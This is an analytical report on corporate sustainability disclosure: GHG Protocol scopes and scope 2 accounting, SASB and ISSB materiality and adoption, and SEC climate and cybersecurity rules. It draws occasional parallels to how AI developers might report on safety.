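The scopes count many emissions more than once, and this is deliberate. Imagine a gas-fired power station that emits 1,000 tonnes a year and sells all its electricity to one factory. The factory emits another 200 tonnes from its own furnaces and sells everything it makes to one retailer. Leaving out other suppliers and activities, the three companies would report these figures in tonnes:

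| | Scope 1 | Scope 2 | Scope 3 | Company total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power company | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Factory | 200 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,200 |
| Retailer | 0 | 0 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Sum | 1,200 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 3,400 |

Only 1,200 tonnes enter the atmosphere, but the company totals correctly add up to 3,400. The power company could switch to a cleaner fuel, the factory could use less electricity, and the retailer could find another supplier, so each has a reason to know about the same 1,000 tonnes.

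Adding up scope 1 alone gives the right total if all the companies draw their organisational boundaries the same way. The partners also tried to stop two companies from counting the same emissions within scope 2. Under the 2001 edition, a utility that bought electricity to resell could count the emissions in scope 2, and so could its customer. In 2004 the partners moved electricity for resale to the utility's scope 3. Scope 3 has no such protection. If a wholesaler stood between the factory and the retailer, the wholesaler and the retailer would both report the same 1,200 tonnes there.

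The OECD's rule for research spending, by contrast, avoids double counting. Emissions reports are better suited to managing one company's emissions than to calculating an industry's total. The separate scopes at least let a reader see which figures can be added across companies, which is impossible when a company publishes only a total.

### Two figures for the same electricity

Scope 2 became more contentious as companies began to buy renewable power. A company on a shared grid can't tell which power station produced its electricity, but it can buy renewable energy certificates. Each one certifies that a generator produced a megawatt-hour of renewable electricity, and the generator can sell the certificate separately from the electricity. The 2004 standard already included the idea, with the aluminium company Alcoa as an example. Alcoa counted a reduction of over 6.3 million kilograms of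 carbon dioxide a year from buying certificates, according to the summary in Altiorem's *The greenhouse gas protocol*.

In 2015 GHG Protocol compromised by asking companies for two Scope 2 figures, which its *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) defines. The location-based figure uses the average emissions of the grid where a company operates, regardless of what electricity the company buys. The market-based figure uses the emissions of the electricity the company has chosen to buy, including through certificates. Every company has to report the location-based figure, and those in markets with contracts or certificates have to report both.

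A small invented grid shows how the two relate. Companies A and B each use 1,000 megawatt-hours a year. A wind farm supplies half the electricity and a gas plant supplies the rest, emitting 400 tonnes. A buys certificates for all the wind power and B buys none.

| | A (tonnes) | B (tonnes) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location-based | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Market-based, B uses the residual mix | 0 | 400 | 400 |
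| Market-based, B uses the grid average | 0 | 200 | 200 |

The residual mix is the electricity left over after buyers have claimed theirs, which in this example is all gas. If B uses the residual mix, the market-based figures add up correctly. But where no residual mix is available, the current guidance lets a company use the grid average. B then takes credit for half of the wind power that A has already claimed, and 200 tonnes from the gas plant are missing from every company's market-based figure. GHG Protocol has proposed requiring companies to assume fossil power instead.

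The gas plant burns the same amount of gas in all three cases. A's purchase helps the climate only if the money leads somebody to build a wind farm, or keeps one running that would otherwise have closed.

Critics argue that most certificates do neither. Anders Bjørn and colleagues (2022), in *Renewable energy certificates threaten the integrity of corporate science-based targets*, looked at 115 companies that had set emission targets. The companies' combined reported scope 2 emissions fell fast enough between 2015 and 2019 to fit a path to 1.5°C of warming. Without the reductions due to certificates, they fell only just fast enough for the looser goal of keeping warming well below 2°C. The researchers estimated that if the trend continued, 42% of the companies' promised scope 2 cuts would not happen in the real world.

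This calculation assumes that certificates lead to no extra renewable generation, as earlier studies had suggested. That seems reasonable for cheap certificates from a decades-old dam, but it would be unfair to a company whose long-term contract helped a developer finance a new wind farm. The market-based method counts both purchases as zero emissions.

A company can also match all its electricity use with clean power while its total emissions rise. *How Amazon matched its global energy use with clean power* (Holder, 2026) reports that this happened at Amazon. This is weaker evidence against certificates than it might appear, because Amazon's total also includes emissions from delivery vans, buildings and suppliers. But it does show that readers can learn little about the rest of a company from a claim about its electricity.

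Despite its problems, the 2015 compromise requires companies to publish the location-based figure as well, so a sceptic can ignore the certificates and still have something to compare. AI labs that disagreed about whether to measure safety work against research compute or total compute could likewise publish both shares.

### Solar power at night

The market-based method mostly works on annual totals, so a company can use solar certificates from the middle of the day to cover the electricity it uses at midnight. Suppose a data centre uses 10 megawatt-hours every hour, or 240 a day, and its owner buys all the output of a solar farm that produces 30 megawatt-hours an hour for eight hours a day. The daily totals match, so the owner can report 100% renewable electricity. If the owner had to match each hour separately, only the 80 megawatt-hours used while the sun is shining would count, a third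 of the data centre's consumption.

In October 2025, GHG Protocol proposed requiring hourly matching from large organisations. The electricity would also have to come from somewhere that could plausibly deliver it to the buyer. Smaller organisations could keep matching annually, and companies without hourly meter readings could estimate them from standard profiles. The proposal would also protect existing long-term contracts.

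The consultation ran until the end of January 2026 and drew 1,072 responses. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Summary* (2026) breaks down the 909 answers that rated hourly matching. The table leaves out neutral ratings and several respondent groups, including consultants, energy suppliers and industry groups.

| Respondents | Number | Support | Little or no support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 429 | 12% | 82% |
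| Non-profit organisations | 71 | 49% | 45% |
| Academics | 31 | 48% | 45% |
| Data and software providers | 21 | 81% | 19% |
| Assurance providers | 6 | 0% | 83% |
| All respondents | 909 | 22% | 70% |

Companies gave almost half of the ratings, so the overall result mostly reflects their opinion. Predictably, firms that would have to collect the data opposed the proposal, and firms that might sell the software supported it. People without an obvious commercial interest were split. The consultation also did not use a random sample, and companies that expected to lose from the change had more reason to respond.

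The arguments matter more than the vote. Of the supporters, 96% agreed that hourly matching would better reflect how a grid operates and prevent claims such as using solar power at night. Some cited modelling from Princeton, the Technical University of Berlin and the International Energy Agency, which suggests that the matching interval can affect how much corporate purchases change a grid's emissions. Of the opponents, 87% feared that the requirement would discourage companies around the world from buying clean power at all, and 86% objected to the burden of data and audits. Others pointed out that companies could comply by buying power from old plants, since hourly matching does not require new ones.

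This dispute stems from different views of what the scope 2 figure is for. Some respondents want it to describe a company's electricity use as accurately as possible. Others regard the market-based figure as a record of purchases, which needs no physical link to the electricity a company uses. Some judge a rule mainly by how much clean power it leads people to build. A measure that serves one of these purposes well can serve another badly. In July 2026 the board that oversees the standards asked its experts to develop several market-based approaches, reflecting different theories of how companies can drive change. It has not settled on a final rule for hourly matching.

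The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which checks companies' emission targets, has moved sooner. It will make major energy users disclose how closely their electricity use matches renewable generation hour by hour, as Wright reported in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs* (2026). Holder (2026), in *Could new SBTi standards force corporates to overhaul their clean power claims?*, expected SBTi's guidance to significantly affect how companies talk about their climate work. Disclosing the match is a much lighter duty than having to achieve it. At least some companies can already do this, since Google tracks its clean energy by the hour, as Stauffer described in *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* (2026).

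### The joint standard with ISO

Hourly matching is part of a revision of the whole Protocol that began with a public survey in November 2022. In September 2025, GHG Protocol agreed to write its standards jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose ISO 14064-1 covers the same subject. According to GHG Protocol's *Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard (Corporate Standard), Version 3.0 Standard Development Plan* (2026), the partners intend to merge their main rules on company emissions into one document under both names.

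GHG Protocol and ISO plan to publish a draft for consultation in the second quarter of 2027 and the final standard in the fourth quarter of 2028. In December 2025, GHG Protocol still expected to consult in mid-2026 and finish by the end of 2027. It says the delay is mainly due to fitting in ISO's procedures. GHG Protocol's board and steering committee must approve the text, and so must an ISO committee. The ISO vote requires a two-thirds majority of the committee's permanent members, with no more than a quarter of all votes against. If the schedule holds, the main standard will have gone 24 years between editions. GHG Protocol intends to consider revisions every five years after that.

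Besides the new boundary rules, the working drafts would make scope 3 reporting compulsory and let a company exclude at most 1% of its scope 1 emissions and 1% of its scope 2 emissions. The partners are also considering extending the two-figure approach to the whole report. GHG Protocol (2026) describes three statements: one for physical emissions, one for emissions after certificates and similar contracts, and one for the estimated effect of a company's actions on emissions elsewhere. A steelmaker that paid for a cleaner process at someone else's plant could then take credit in the third statement without changing the first.

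The revision has also brought disputes about who writes the rules. Accounting Today's *Dispute over counting forest carbon roils global standard-setter* (2026) reported that a scientist resigned from WRI over how the Protocol counts the carbon in forests. Aronoff (2026), in *Did the Forestry Industry Just Get to Write Its Own Emissions Rules?*, reported the resignations of two researchers along with accusations of industry capture and secret working groups. In October 2026 a coalition of civil society organisations published principles for corporate standards, including balanced participation and safeguards against conflicts of interest. WRI welcomed the principles in *WRI Welcomes New Principles for Good Governance in Corporate Standards* (2026).

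The accusations don't establish that the forestry industry got the rules it wanted. But they are a predictable drawback of the method Ranganathan chose in the 1990s. Companies that help to write a standard are more likely to use it, but they also know which details will matter most to their own figures. The stakes were much lower when reporting was voluntary and few investors read the results. Worland (2026) writes in *Carbon Accounting May Be the Most Important Climate Fight* that executives who have been talking openly tend to become guarded or go quiet when he brings up carbon accounting.

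### From questionnaires to laws

Use of the Protocol was voluntary at first. The 2004 standard did not ask companies to send their results to WRI or the WBCSD, and it left others to decide how outside checks should be done. Companies adopted it anyway because they expected regulation and wanted to know where they stood. Some hoped to save energy. Cynthia Cummis, who joined the team later, thought reputation mattered most, because once one company had joined a voluntary programme, its competitors did not want to be left behind. She recalled little pressure from politicians or investors in the late 1990s.

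The standard spread partly because other organisations needed one. By 2004 the Environmental Protection Agency's Climate Leaders, WWF's Climate Savers and California's emissions registry were using it. Industry groups for aluminium, paper and cement had worked with the partners on calculation tools for their members. New programmes didn't have to develop their own method, and a company that joined two of them could reuse much of its work.

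Investor pressure, which the Protocol could not create by itself, came largely through CDP, a non-profit founded in 2000 as the Carbon Disclosure Project. CDP sends companies a yearly questionnaire on behalf of investors and, increasingly, of large customers. A request on behalf of many large shareholders is harder to ignore than a request from one, especially when CDP publishes who answered. The questionnaire also gave companies a common place to report their emissions figures and a yearly deadline.

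Fewer than 5,000 companies disclosed environmental information through CDP in 2014, fewer than 10,000 did in 2020, and more than 22,000 did in 2025. Not all of them report a full set of emissions, so the number that use the Protocol may be lower. In 2023, 97% of the S&P 500 companies that disclosed to CDP used the Protocol.

Companies also report emissions so that the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) will validate their emission targets. More than 10,000 companies now have validated targets, and over 2,300 of them have made net-zero commitments. Before SBTi validates a target, the company has to calculate its emissions under the Protocol's rules for all three scopes, including Scope 3, which is optional under the 2004 standard.

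By the time legislators wanted compulsory reporting, thousands of companies already had staff, software and past figures in the Protocol's format, so citing it was much easier than designing something new. Britain made listed companies report their emissions from 2013 but let them choose a recognised method. More than 40 jurisdictions have adopted or proposed plans to adopt the ISSB's climate standard, which requires emissions figures that follow the Protocol. The European Union's reporting standard directs companies to consider the Protocol's requirements, and California is developing a programme that will require companies to disclose emissions in all three scopes.

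This order was probably important. In the late 1990s a compulsory standard would have faced opposition from companies that had never measured their emissions. But the British law came about 15 years after the partnership's launch, and for most of that time companies could decide for themselves what to report under scope 3.

### What technology companies left out

Lena Klaaßen and Christian Stoll of the Technical University of Munich estimated scope 3 emissions for each of 56 technology companies in a standardised way, filling in the categories that the company had omitted or covered only partly. They then compared their estimates with what the companies had disclosed.

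The corporate reports omitted about half of the total emissions, or 391 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. Of this, 202 million tonnes were upstream, in the supply chain, and 189 million were downstream, mostly from the use of products. Emissions calculated with the standardised method were 99% higher than reported for software and service companies and 110% higher for hardware companies.

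The median company's emissions rose fourfold, while the combined total only about doubled, so the typical company had left out a much larger share of its emissions than the few big emitters that dominate the total. A ranking based on the companies' own figures would partly have reflected how much each had left out.

Klaaßen and Stoll also found that many companies gave different emission figures in different places, according to the TUM School of Management (2021). This is harder to excuse than omitting a category of scope 3, which may comply with the 2004 standard. A company that gives investors a higher figure in a questionnaire than it prints in its own report has evidently calculated the higher figure.

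The 391 million tonnes are an estimate, since unreported emissions can't be looked up. Another method of filling in the missing data would give a different number, but it would have to be very different to make the gap unimportant. Stoll concluded that voluntary guidelines alone were unlikely to produce accurate disclosure and called for binding rules. The lesson for AI safety is that if a standard makes the most expensive or embarrassing category optional, many companies will leave it blank, and readers will mistake their totals for complete ones.

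### Emissions after Britain made reporting compulsory

More complete figures are useful only if someone acts on them. Benedikt Downar and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, tested whether the British law of 2013 changed what companies emitted. They used a method called difference-in-differences, comparing companies that had to report with similar European companies that did not, before and after the law took effect. If emissions had fallen by 12% in the British group and 4% in the other, for example, they would attribute the 8-percentage-point difference to the law.

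They found that the British companies reduced their emissions by about 8% relative to the European group. The British companies' gross margins did not change significantly, so the cuts do not seem to have been very expensive.

A particular strength of the study is its emissions data, which came from industrial plants in the EU's carbon trading system. These plants had to measure and report their emissions whether or not the British law applied to their owners, so the researchers had figures from before 2013 and did not need to rely on what companies chose to put in their annual reports. A public EU register already listed each plant's emissions, so the law's main effect was to make each company publish a total for the whole business in a document that its shareholders and competitors read. That seems to have been enough to change some decisions.

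The main weakness, as is usual with this design, is that any other change that affected British companies but not the European ones around 2013, such as a new energy policy, could account for part of the 8%. The plants in the trading system are also mostly power stations and heavy industry, where a company can reduce emissions by changing its own fuel or equipment. The British law covered only direct emissions and purchased energy, so the study can't show whether compulsory reporting would have the same effect on emissions from supply chains and products, where Klaaßen and Stoll found the missing half of emissions.

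## From SASB to the ISSB: reporting what matters to investors, from 2011

A company that follows the Greenhouse Gas Protocol knows in advance what it has to measure. Sustainability in general is harder to report on because it can include water use, workplace injuries, data privacy, bribery and dozens of other subjects, too many for any company to cover in useful detail. The Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB) therefore chose a short list of subjects for each industry. Its successor, the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), built the lists into standards that 35 jurisdictions had adopted by July 2026, although "adopted" can mean several things.

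### A short list for each industry

Jean Rogers, an environmental engineer and sustainability consultant, launched SASB in 2011. She modelled it on the Financial Accounting Standards Board, the private body that writes American accounting rules (Gadinis and Fregoni, *Beyond the Brussels Effect*, 2025). SASB designed its standards for companies' filings with securities regulators, so it based its test of what to report on US securities law. A topic belonged in a standard if it was likely to be financially material.

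Which sustainability issues matter to investors depends on the business. A water shortage can shut down a brewery but hardly affects an advertising agency. SASB therefore created its own classification, which sorted companies into 77 industries by the sustainability risks they shared, and then chose topics for each industry separately. Under its 2017 conceptual framework, a topic had to be able to affect a company's value, interest investors, be relevant across the industry, be something companies could act on, and have broad support among investors and companies.

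These tests ruled out most of the possible combinations. SASB's 77 industries and 26 general categories of issue could be combined in 2,002 ways. The standards contain just over 400 pairings of an industry with a topic, according to the IFRS Foundation's *Priorities for the next phase of SASB enhancements* (2026), so SASB kept roughly a fifth. That is between five and six topics per industry, few enough for a company to answer and an investor to read.

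Each topic has one or more metrics, each with a technical protocol that defines its terms. SASB reused existing metrics where it could, drawing on more than 200 organisations, such as the World Health Organization and the US Environmental Protection Agency, according to the IFRS Foundation's *SASB Standards and other ESG frameworks*. For example, a factory that already counted injuries for a safety regulator didn't have to count them a different way for SASB.

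The method handles new risks poorly. It works best when an issue has already cost several companies money, because investors then ask about it and companies find it hard to deny that it matters. A risk that has not yet reduced any company's profits is unlikely to pass all five tests, however serious it is.

### The software standard has no topic on AI

An AI developer would most likely use SASB's standard for software and IT services. It has six topics, and the table gives some of the metrics for each.

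| Topic | Examples of what a company reports |
|---|---|
| Environmental footprint of hardware | Energy used, share from the grid and share from renewables; water used |
| Data privacy and freedom of expression | Number of users whose data the company uses for secondary purposes; government requests for user data |
| Data security | Number of data breaches and of users affected |
| Global, diverse and skilled workforce | Share of employees who need a work visa; employee engagement |
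| Intellectual property and competitive behaviour | Losses from legal proceedings over anti-competitive behaviour |
| Systemic risks from technology disruptions | Number of service disruptions; total customer downtime |

The list is a fair summary of what could go wrong at a large software company in the 2010s. Some of it applies to AI developers too, especially the energy and water that data centres use. But none of the topics or metrics is about AI. If a criminal used a developer's model to break into a hospital's computers, the developer would have no data breach or service disruption of its own to report. The standard also has no metric for testing a product for dangerous uses before release, or for the staff and money that go into preventing them.

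The standard is more useful as an example of how to write metrics. It includes "activity metrics", such as the number of licences or subscriptions and the company's data processing capacity, which help readers put the other figures in proportion. Two breaches in a year mean something different at a firm with a thousand subscribers than at one with a hundred million. OpenAI's 2023 compute pledge would have been easier to follow if OpenAI had agreed to publish its total compute in the same way each year.

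Several metrics in the standard require a description instead of a number. For example, companies describe their approach to data security risks, including any outside cybersecurity standards they use. Investors can learn something from these descriptions, but they may be unable to rank two companies even when both have answered fully.

### Do the topics predict share prices?

SASB's approach gained much credibility from a study that seemed to show its topics could help investors make money. In *Corporate Sustainability: First Evidence on Materiality*, Mozaffar Khan, George Serafeim and Aaron Yoon (2016) used SASB's lists to separate the material issues in American companies' existing sustainability ratings from the immaterial ones, industry by industry. They calculated how much each company's rating had changed beyond what changes in its size, profitability and similar characteristics would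 explain, then tracked how its shares performed.

Companies with good ratings on the material issues significantly outperformed companies with poor ratings on them, while good ratings on the immaterial issues made no significant difference. This suggested that SASB had picked the right issues. Earlier researchers had mostly lumped all the issues together and found mixed evidence.

In *Corporate Sustainability: A Model Uncertainty Analysis of Materiality* (2022), Luca Berchicci and Andrew King reproduced the original estimate and then varied the modelling choices behind it. The result did not hold across reasonable alternatives, and they concluded that it was probably a statistical artefact.

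Such a study involves many small decisions, including how to match ratings to topics, which company characteristics to adjust for and how to weight the shares in a portfolio. Ten decisions with two defensible options each produce 1,024 versions of the analysis. Even if the topics had no connection with returns, about 51 of those versions would, on average, be significant at the usual 5% level. Khan and his colleagues could have reached a significant result by chance through sensible choices, without looking for one.

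The share prices also came from years before SASB had finished its standards, so the people who chose the topics could have known which issues had recently been expensive for companies. A fairer test would use only returns from the years after SASB finished the standards.

The reanalysis removes the best-known evidence that SASB's topics predict returns, but it doesn't show that they are the wrong topics. Predicting returns is a stricter test than materiality. If investors read about a company's data breaches and mark down its shares the same day, the information has influenced their decisions, but nobody can profit from it a month later. SASB's lists are probably best understood as an informed consensus about what investors want to know, and nobody has firmly established that a company will do better financially by improving its performance on the listed topics.

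### Four headings and two mergers

In 2015 the Financial Stability Board, an international group of financial regulators, set up the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD). The task force organised climate disclosure under four headings: governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets.

Suppose a brewer depends on a river that is drying up. Under governance, it would report which directors oversee the problem and how often managers brief them. Under strategy, it would explain how a shortage could affect its sales and costs, and whether the business could cope if the river fell by a third. Under risk management, it would describe how its staff identify, rank and track such threats. Under metrics and targets, it might report how much water it uses per litre of beer and its target for reducing that by 2030.

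Three of the four headings are mainly about practices. A reader could learn that the brewer has a diligent committee and a sensible plan without finding out whether it uses less water than it did five years ago. Only the last heading requires figures, and the task force's recommendations were too general to specify the most useful figures for every industry, which SASB's standards could do. In the IFRS Foundation's terms, the recommendations are a framework, which sets out principles and broad topics, while SASB's documents are standards, which have specific requirements that different companies can follow in the same way.

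By the late 2010s companies also faced questionnaires from CDP and standards from the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI). GRI was founded in 1997, and its standards cover a company's effects on the world. Many companies answered several overlapping sets of questions a year. In September 2020 five of the organisations, including SASB and GRI, announced a shared plan to make their work fit together.

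SASB merged with the International Integrated Reporting Council in June 2021 to form the Value Reporting Foundation. That November, at the UN climate conference in Glasgow, the IFRS Foundation announced the ISSB. The IFRS Foundation already oversaw the accounting standards that companies use in most of the world outside the United States. In August 2022 it absorbed the Value Reporting Foundation, along with SASB's standards. The ISSB also adopted the task force's four headings and, after issuing its own standards, took over the monitoring of climate disclosures.

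Those standards, IFRS S1 and IFRS S2, came out in June 2023. S1, the general standard, requires a company to report, under the four headings, any sustainability risk or opportunity that might reasonably affect its prospects. S2 applies the same structure to climate. It also requires scenario analysis (working out how the business would fare in different possible futures) and emissions figures for all three of the Greenhouse Gas Protocol's scopes.

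The ISSB made some allowance for this difficulty. Under S2, companies must use "all reasonable and supportable information" that they can get "without undue cost or effort", and they may estimate their scope 3 emissions. Companies still had trouble when they began applying S2, so in December 2025 the ISSB added reliefs and clarifications that take effect in 2027 (IFRS Foundation, 2025).

Companies that apply the ISSB's standards must also "refer to and consider the applicability of" SASB's, according to ESG Today's *IFRS Foundation Proposes Updates to Agriculture, Power Sector Sustainability Reporting Standards*. A software company has to consider whether data security is a material topic for it, but it can decide that it isn't. It must also report material risks that aren't on SASB's list, because S1 covers every material risk. In theory, S1 already requires an AI developer to report on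 AI dangers that could affect its prospects, even though SASB's software standard has no topic for them. In practice, the developer would have to choose its own metrics, which would again make it hard to compare developers.

### Investors, or everyone affected

The ISSB kept SASB's test of financial materiality, while GRI's standards use impact materiality. The European Union requires both, an approach called double materiality.

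A hypothetical chemicals company makes €100 million a year in profit, and its waste causes illnesses that cost people downstream €40 million. The company expects to pay at most €500,000 in fines. Few investors would change their decisions over half a percent of profits, so the company could leave the waste out of its report under financial materiality but would have to include it under impact materiality.

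Supporters of financial materiality would reply that the gap is smaller than it looks, because costs to other people tend to become costs to the company. If parliament is likely to make polluters pay, the €40 million is already a risk to future profits, and S1 covers future events and indirect effects. They also argue that investors make a fairly specific kind of decision, so a standard-setter can ask them what information they use. A company that must report to everyone affected, including campaigners, neighbours, employees and regulators, may produce a long report that is not much use to any of them. Gadinis and Fregoni think the familiar investor test made the ISSB's standards much easier for companies and governments to accept.

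The other side's best answer is that the company has to report the waste only once someone is likely to make it pay, and people who might press for a law to make it pay need the information before then. Susanne Stormer, who chairs GRI, argued in Sustainability Online's *GRI calls for 'seamless' global sustainability reporting system* (2026) that impact reporting also helps to identify emerging and systemic risks. Those risks matter to some investors too, because a pension fund that owns shares in the chemicals company may also own the water utility downstream, and so lose money from the illness and pollution even if the chemicals company never does.

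Many companies do both. GRI reported in December 2026 that 75% of the companies using its standards also disclose financially material sustainability information, and that 80% of those reporting with the ISSB's standards refer to GRI. GRI was arguing for a combined system when it published these figures, and a reference to GRI can be brief. Still, large companies don't seem to find the two approaches incompatible.

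The case for impact materiality is stronger for AI developers than for most companies. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so an accident that did damage worth ten times a developer's value would be as bad for them as one that did a thousand times its value. A serious risk of either would be financially material, and the developer would have to report it. But a standard written for investors gives the developer no reason to distinguish between the two, although the difference would matter enormously to everyone else.

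### What it means to adopt the standards

The ISSB can't require any company to report. Its standards become binding only when a government or regulator adopts them, and that body decides which companies they cover and from what date.

S&P Global's *Where does the world stand on ISSB adoption?* (2026) counted 35 jurisdictions that had adopted the standards by July 22, 2026, and another 11 that planned to. S&P Global (2026) had counted 21 adopters at the start of the year and 28 in its April edition.

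These figures include jurisdictions where companies may use the standards but don't have to. The IFRS Foundation (2025) announced a total of 36 jurisdictions in June 2025, but that total also included those still finalising their plans, so the comparable S&P Global figure is 46.

The IFRS Foundation published detailed profiles of 17 of its 36 jurisdictions and shorter descriptions of 16 more. ResponsibleUs' *IFRS* reports that 14 of the 17 aimed to adopt the ISSB standards in full, two aimed to adopt only the climate requirements, and one only part of the standards. ESG News reported that 12 of the other 16, including Canada and Japan, proposed full or close alignment. Three would use key parts of the standards, and one was still considering whether to allow them.

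Some of the decisions that S&P Global described show how much the details vary.

| Jurisdiction | Position in mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Bangladesh | Adopted S1 and S2 after a consultation |
| South Korea | Large listed companies must report from 2028; the government lowered the size threshold from 30 trillion to 10 trillion won in assets |
| Brazil | Dropped a requirement for listed companies to report; those that don't use the standards must explain why |
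| New Zealand | Proposed replacing its own climate standard with one based on S2, mandatory only from 2033 |
| Mongolia | Plans to phase in reporting between 2026 and 2032 |

Brazil was one of the earliest countries to adopt the standards. Reporting became compulsory there in January 2026, with the first reports due in 2027. In June the securities regulator withdrew the requirement so that companies could weigh the costs against the benefits, though Brazil still counts as an adopter. South Korea moved towards compulsory reporting, partly because conflict in the Middle East had raised energy prices and the government wanted companies to manage that risk better.

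### Why the standards spread, and why the United States stayed out

Gadinis and Fregoni argue that the ISSB succeeded because it built on SASB's standards, which companies and investors had helped develop. As a result, many large firms knew how to use them before any government took an interest. Europe wrote a more ambitious law, then cut back its scope after companies complained about the cost. On this view, governments adopted the ISSB's standards because they were practical, and no powerful country had to push for them.

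This explanation clearly has some merit, and the Greenhouse Gas Protocol spread in a similar way. But it is hard to separate from other explanations that Gadinis and Fregoni mention. The IFRS Foundation already had close relationships with the authorities that use its accounting standards. The International Organization of Securities Commissions, which brings together market regulators from 130 jurisdictions, endorsed S1 and S2 soon after they came out. And financial regulators created the task force behind the four headings, so it was not purely a market initiative.

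GRI's standards are older than SASB's, and companies adopted them voluntarily. Its chief executive, Robin Hodess, calls using them "the norm for most large companies". But securities regulators backed the ISSB, probably partly because GRI has a broader idea of materiality and partly because it had no accounting body behind it. New Zealand's decision suggests another reason. The country already had a working climate standard but proposed to switch, mainly because investors treat Australia and New Zealand as a single market and Australia had based its own rules on S2.

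The United States fits the market-built explanation least well. SASB was American and used an American legal test, so American companies should have found its approach the easiest to accept. But when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed its own climate disclosure rule, companies objected, and the SEC weakened the rule before adopting it in March 2024. Opponents sued at once, and the SEC suspended the rule before it took effect. In March 2025, under new leadership, the SEC voted to stop defending it in court.

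On May 29, 2026, the SEC proposed to rescind the whole rule. It now believes that the rule exceeded its legal authority and that the benefits did not justify the costs, according to 3BL's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Climate Disclosure Rules*, written by the consultancy Baker Tilly. Gadinis and Fregoni cite an SEC cost estimate of $864,000 per company, compared with the $533,000 to $677,000 a year that companies already reporting voluntarily said they spent. The rescission was still a proposal in late August. California has passed its own climate reporting laws.

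The SEC presented the proposal as a return to "a materiality-focused approach". American companies would still have to disclose climate risks that are material to investors, as they did before 2024. But Rogers founded SASB because that general duty left companies to decide whether something like water scarcity was material and how to describe it. Without a list of topics or metrics, such a duty tends to produce reports that are hard to compare.

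### Rewriting the technology standards

The ISSB is now revising SASB's lists, which were getting old and were written largely for American companies. In July 2025 it proposed overhauling nine standards, mostly for mining, oil and other extractive industries, and making smaller changes to 41 others, according to the IFRS Foundation's *Enhancing the SASB Standards*. In March 2026 it proposed overhauling three more, covering electricity, agricultural products, and meat and dairy.

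Final versions seem to be some way off. The ISSB discussed responses to the first set of proposals in May 2026 but made no decisions, and it doesn't appear to have issued any of the amendments by late November. The amendments will probably take effect 12 to 18 months after they are issued, a period the board tentatively agreed, according to the IFRS Foundation's *ISSB Update February 2026* (2026).

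The lists' odd status is part of the difficulty. Respondents to the consultation complained of confusion about how SASB's standards relate to the ISSB's, according to Forvis Mazars' *ISSB’s project on enhancing the SASB standards*. *SR News*, a bulletin from Singapore's accountancy body, ISCA, reported that the board was still working on a clarification in October.

AI has come up in plans for the project's next phase. In July 2026 the ISSB's staff gave the board three options. It could overhaul the six technology and communications standards, including the one for software. It could revise the topics and metrics on one or more subjects, such as AI or forced labour, across all 77 industries. Or it could review every industry's list of topics without changing the metrics.

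The staff recommended the technology standards, citing the widespread adoption of AI, new rules on data, and the sector's need for energy, water and critical minerals. Technology companies also made up 38% of the value of the S&P Global 1200, a share index, at the end of April, more than twice the share of any other sector. The IFRS Foundation's *ISSB Update July 2026* (2026) records that all 12 board members agreed on July 22. The staff want most of the work finished before the board's next work plan, which is due to begin in 2028.

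The drawback of this choice is that any new AI metrics will at first apply only to technology companies. If the board had taken up AI as a subject across all industries, it could have considered what a bank or a hospital should report about the AI systems it uses. The staff thought it would be too hard to get detailed advice from so many industries at once, and they were probably right, given how much trouble the ISSB had with the 41 smaller amendments.

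The decision also does not guarantee a safety metric. The staff paper mentions AI's effects on society and the workforce, but the board will include only what could affect a company's prospects. Twenty firms, which account for 74% of the technology sector's value in the index, will have a large stake in the outcome. Sixteen of them are in the United States, where no federal rule requires them to use the standards.

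## The SEC's cybersecurity disclosure rules, 2011 to 2026

The SEC suspended its climate rule before any company had to follow it, but the cybersecurity rule it had adopted eight months earlier did take effect. Since December 2023, American public companies have had to tell investors about a serious cyberattack within days of recognising that it is serious. No auditor or statistician checks these reports. The SEC relies instead on companies' fear of being penalised or sued for misleading investors.

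### From guidance to a rule

At first the SEC saw no need for a rule, because companies already had a general duty to disclose material risks. In October 2011 the staff of its Division of Corporation Finance, which reviews companies' filings, published guidance on how to apply that duty to hacking. The guidance created no new obligations, but it explained where in existing reports a company might have to mention an attack or the risk of one.

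*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) cites several studies in which companies wrote more about cyber risks after new SEC guidance. But the extra text was not always informative. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) summarises research that found an association between the cyber risks companies disclosed and later breaches. This association weakened after the 2011 guidance, because companies began to disclose such risks regardless of how exposed they were. If every company gives the same warning, investors can't use it to tell which ones are in danger.

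In February 2018 the commissioners issued guidance in their own name, which gave it more weight than staff guidance. They told companies to avoid generic disclosure, while accepting that too much detail could help attackers. Each company still decided what to report and when. In April 2018 the SEC penalised the company formerly known as Yahoo, whose security team had learned in December 2014 that hackers had stolen data on hundreds of millions of accounts. Until Yahoo told investors in September 2016, its filings had described breaches only as something that might happen.

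The SEC proposed binding rules in March 2022. Its earlier guidance had produced more disclosure but set no deadline or common format. The SEC had noticed that some attacks appeared in the press but not in the victims' filings, and that companies differed in how much they reported and where in their filings they reported it. It adopted the final rules on July 26, 2023, over the objections of its two Republican commissioners. Erik Gerding, then director of the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance, described their purpose in *Cybersecurity Disclosure* (2023) as giving investors "timely, consistent, and comparable information".

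### Four business days and a yearly account

Weil's *SEC Cybersecurity Incident Disclosure Requirements Begin* summarises the rule's two parts. The first added Item 1.05 to Form 8-K, the report that public companies file after significant events. A company must file under this item within four business days of determining that a cybersecurity incident is material.

The four business days run from the date the company decides the incident is material, not from the attack or its discovery. If a company finds ransomware on its servers on Monday, March 2, and concludes on Thursday, March 12 that the incident is material, its report is due on Wednesday, March 18, twelve business days after the discovery. The company has to decide whether the incident is material "without unreasonable delay", but the SEC did not define how long that is.

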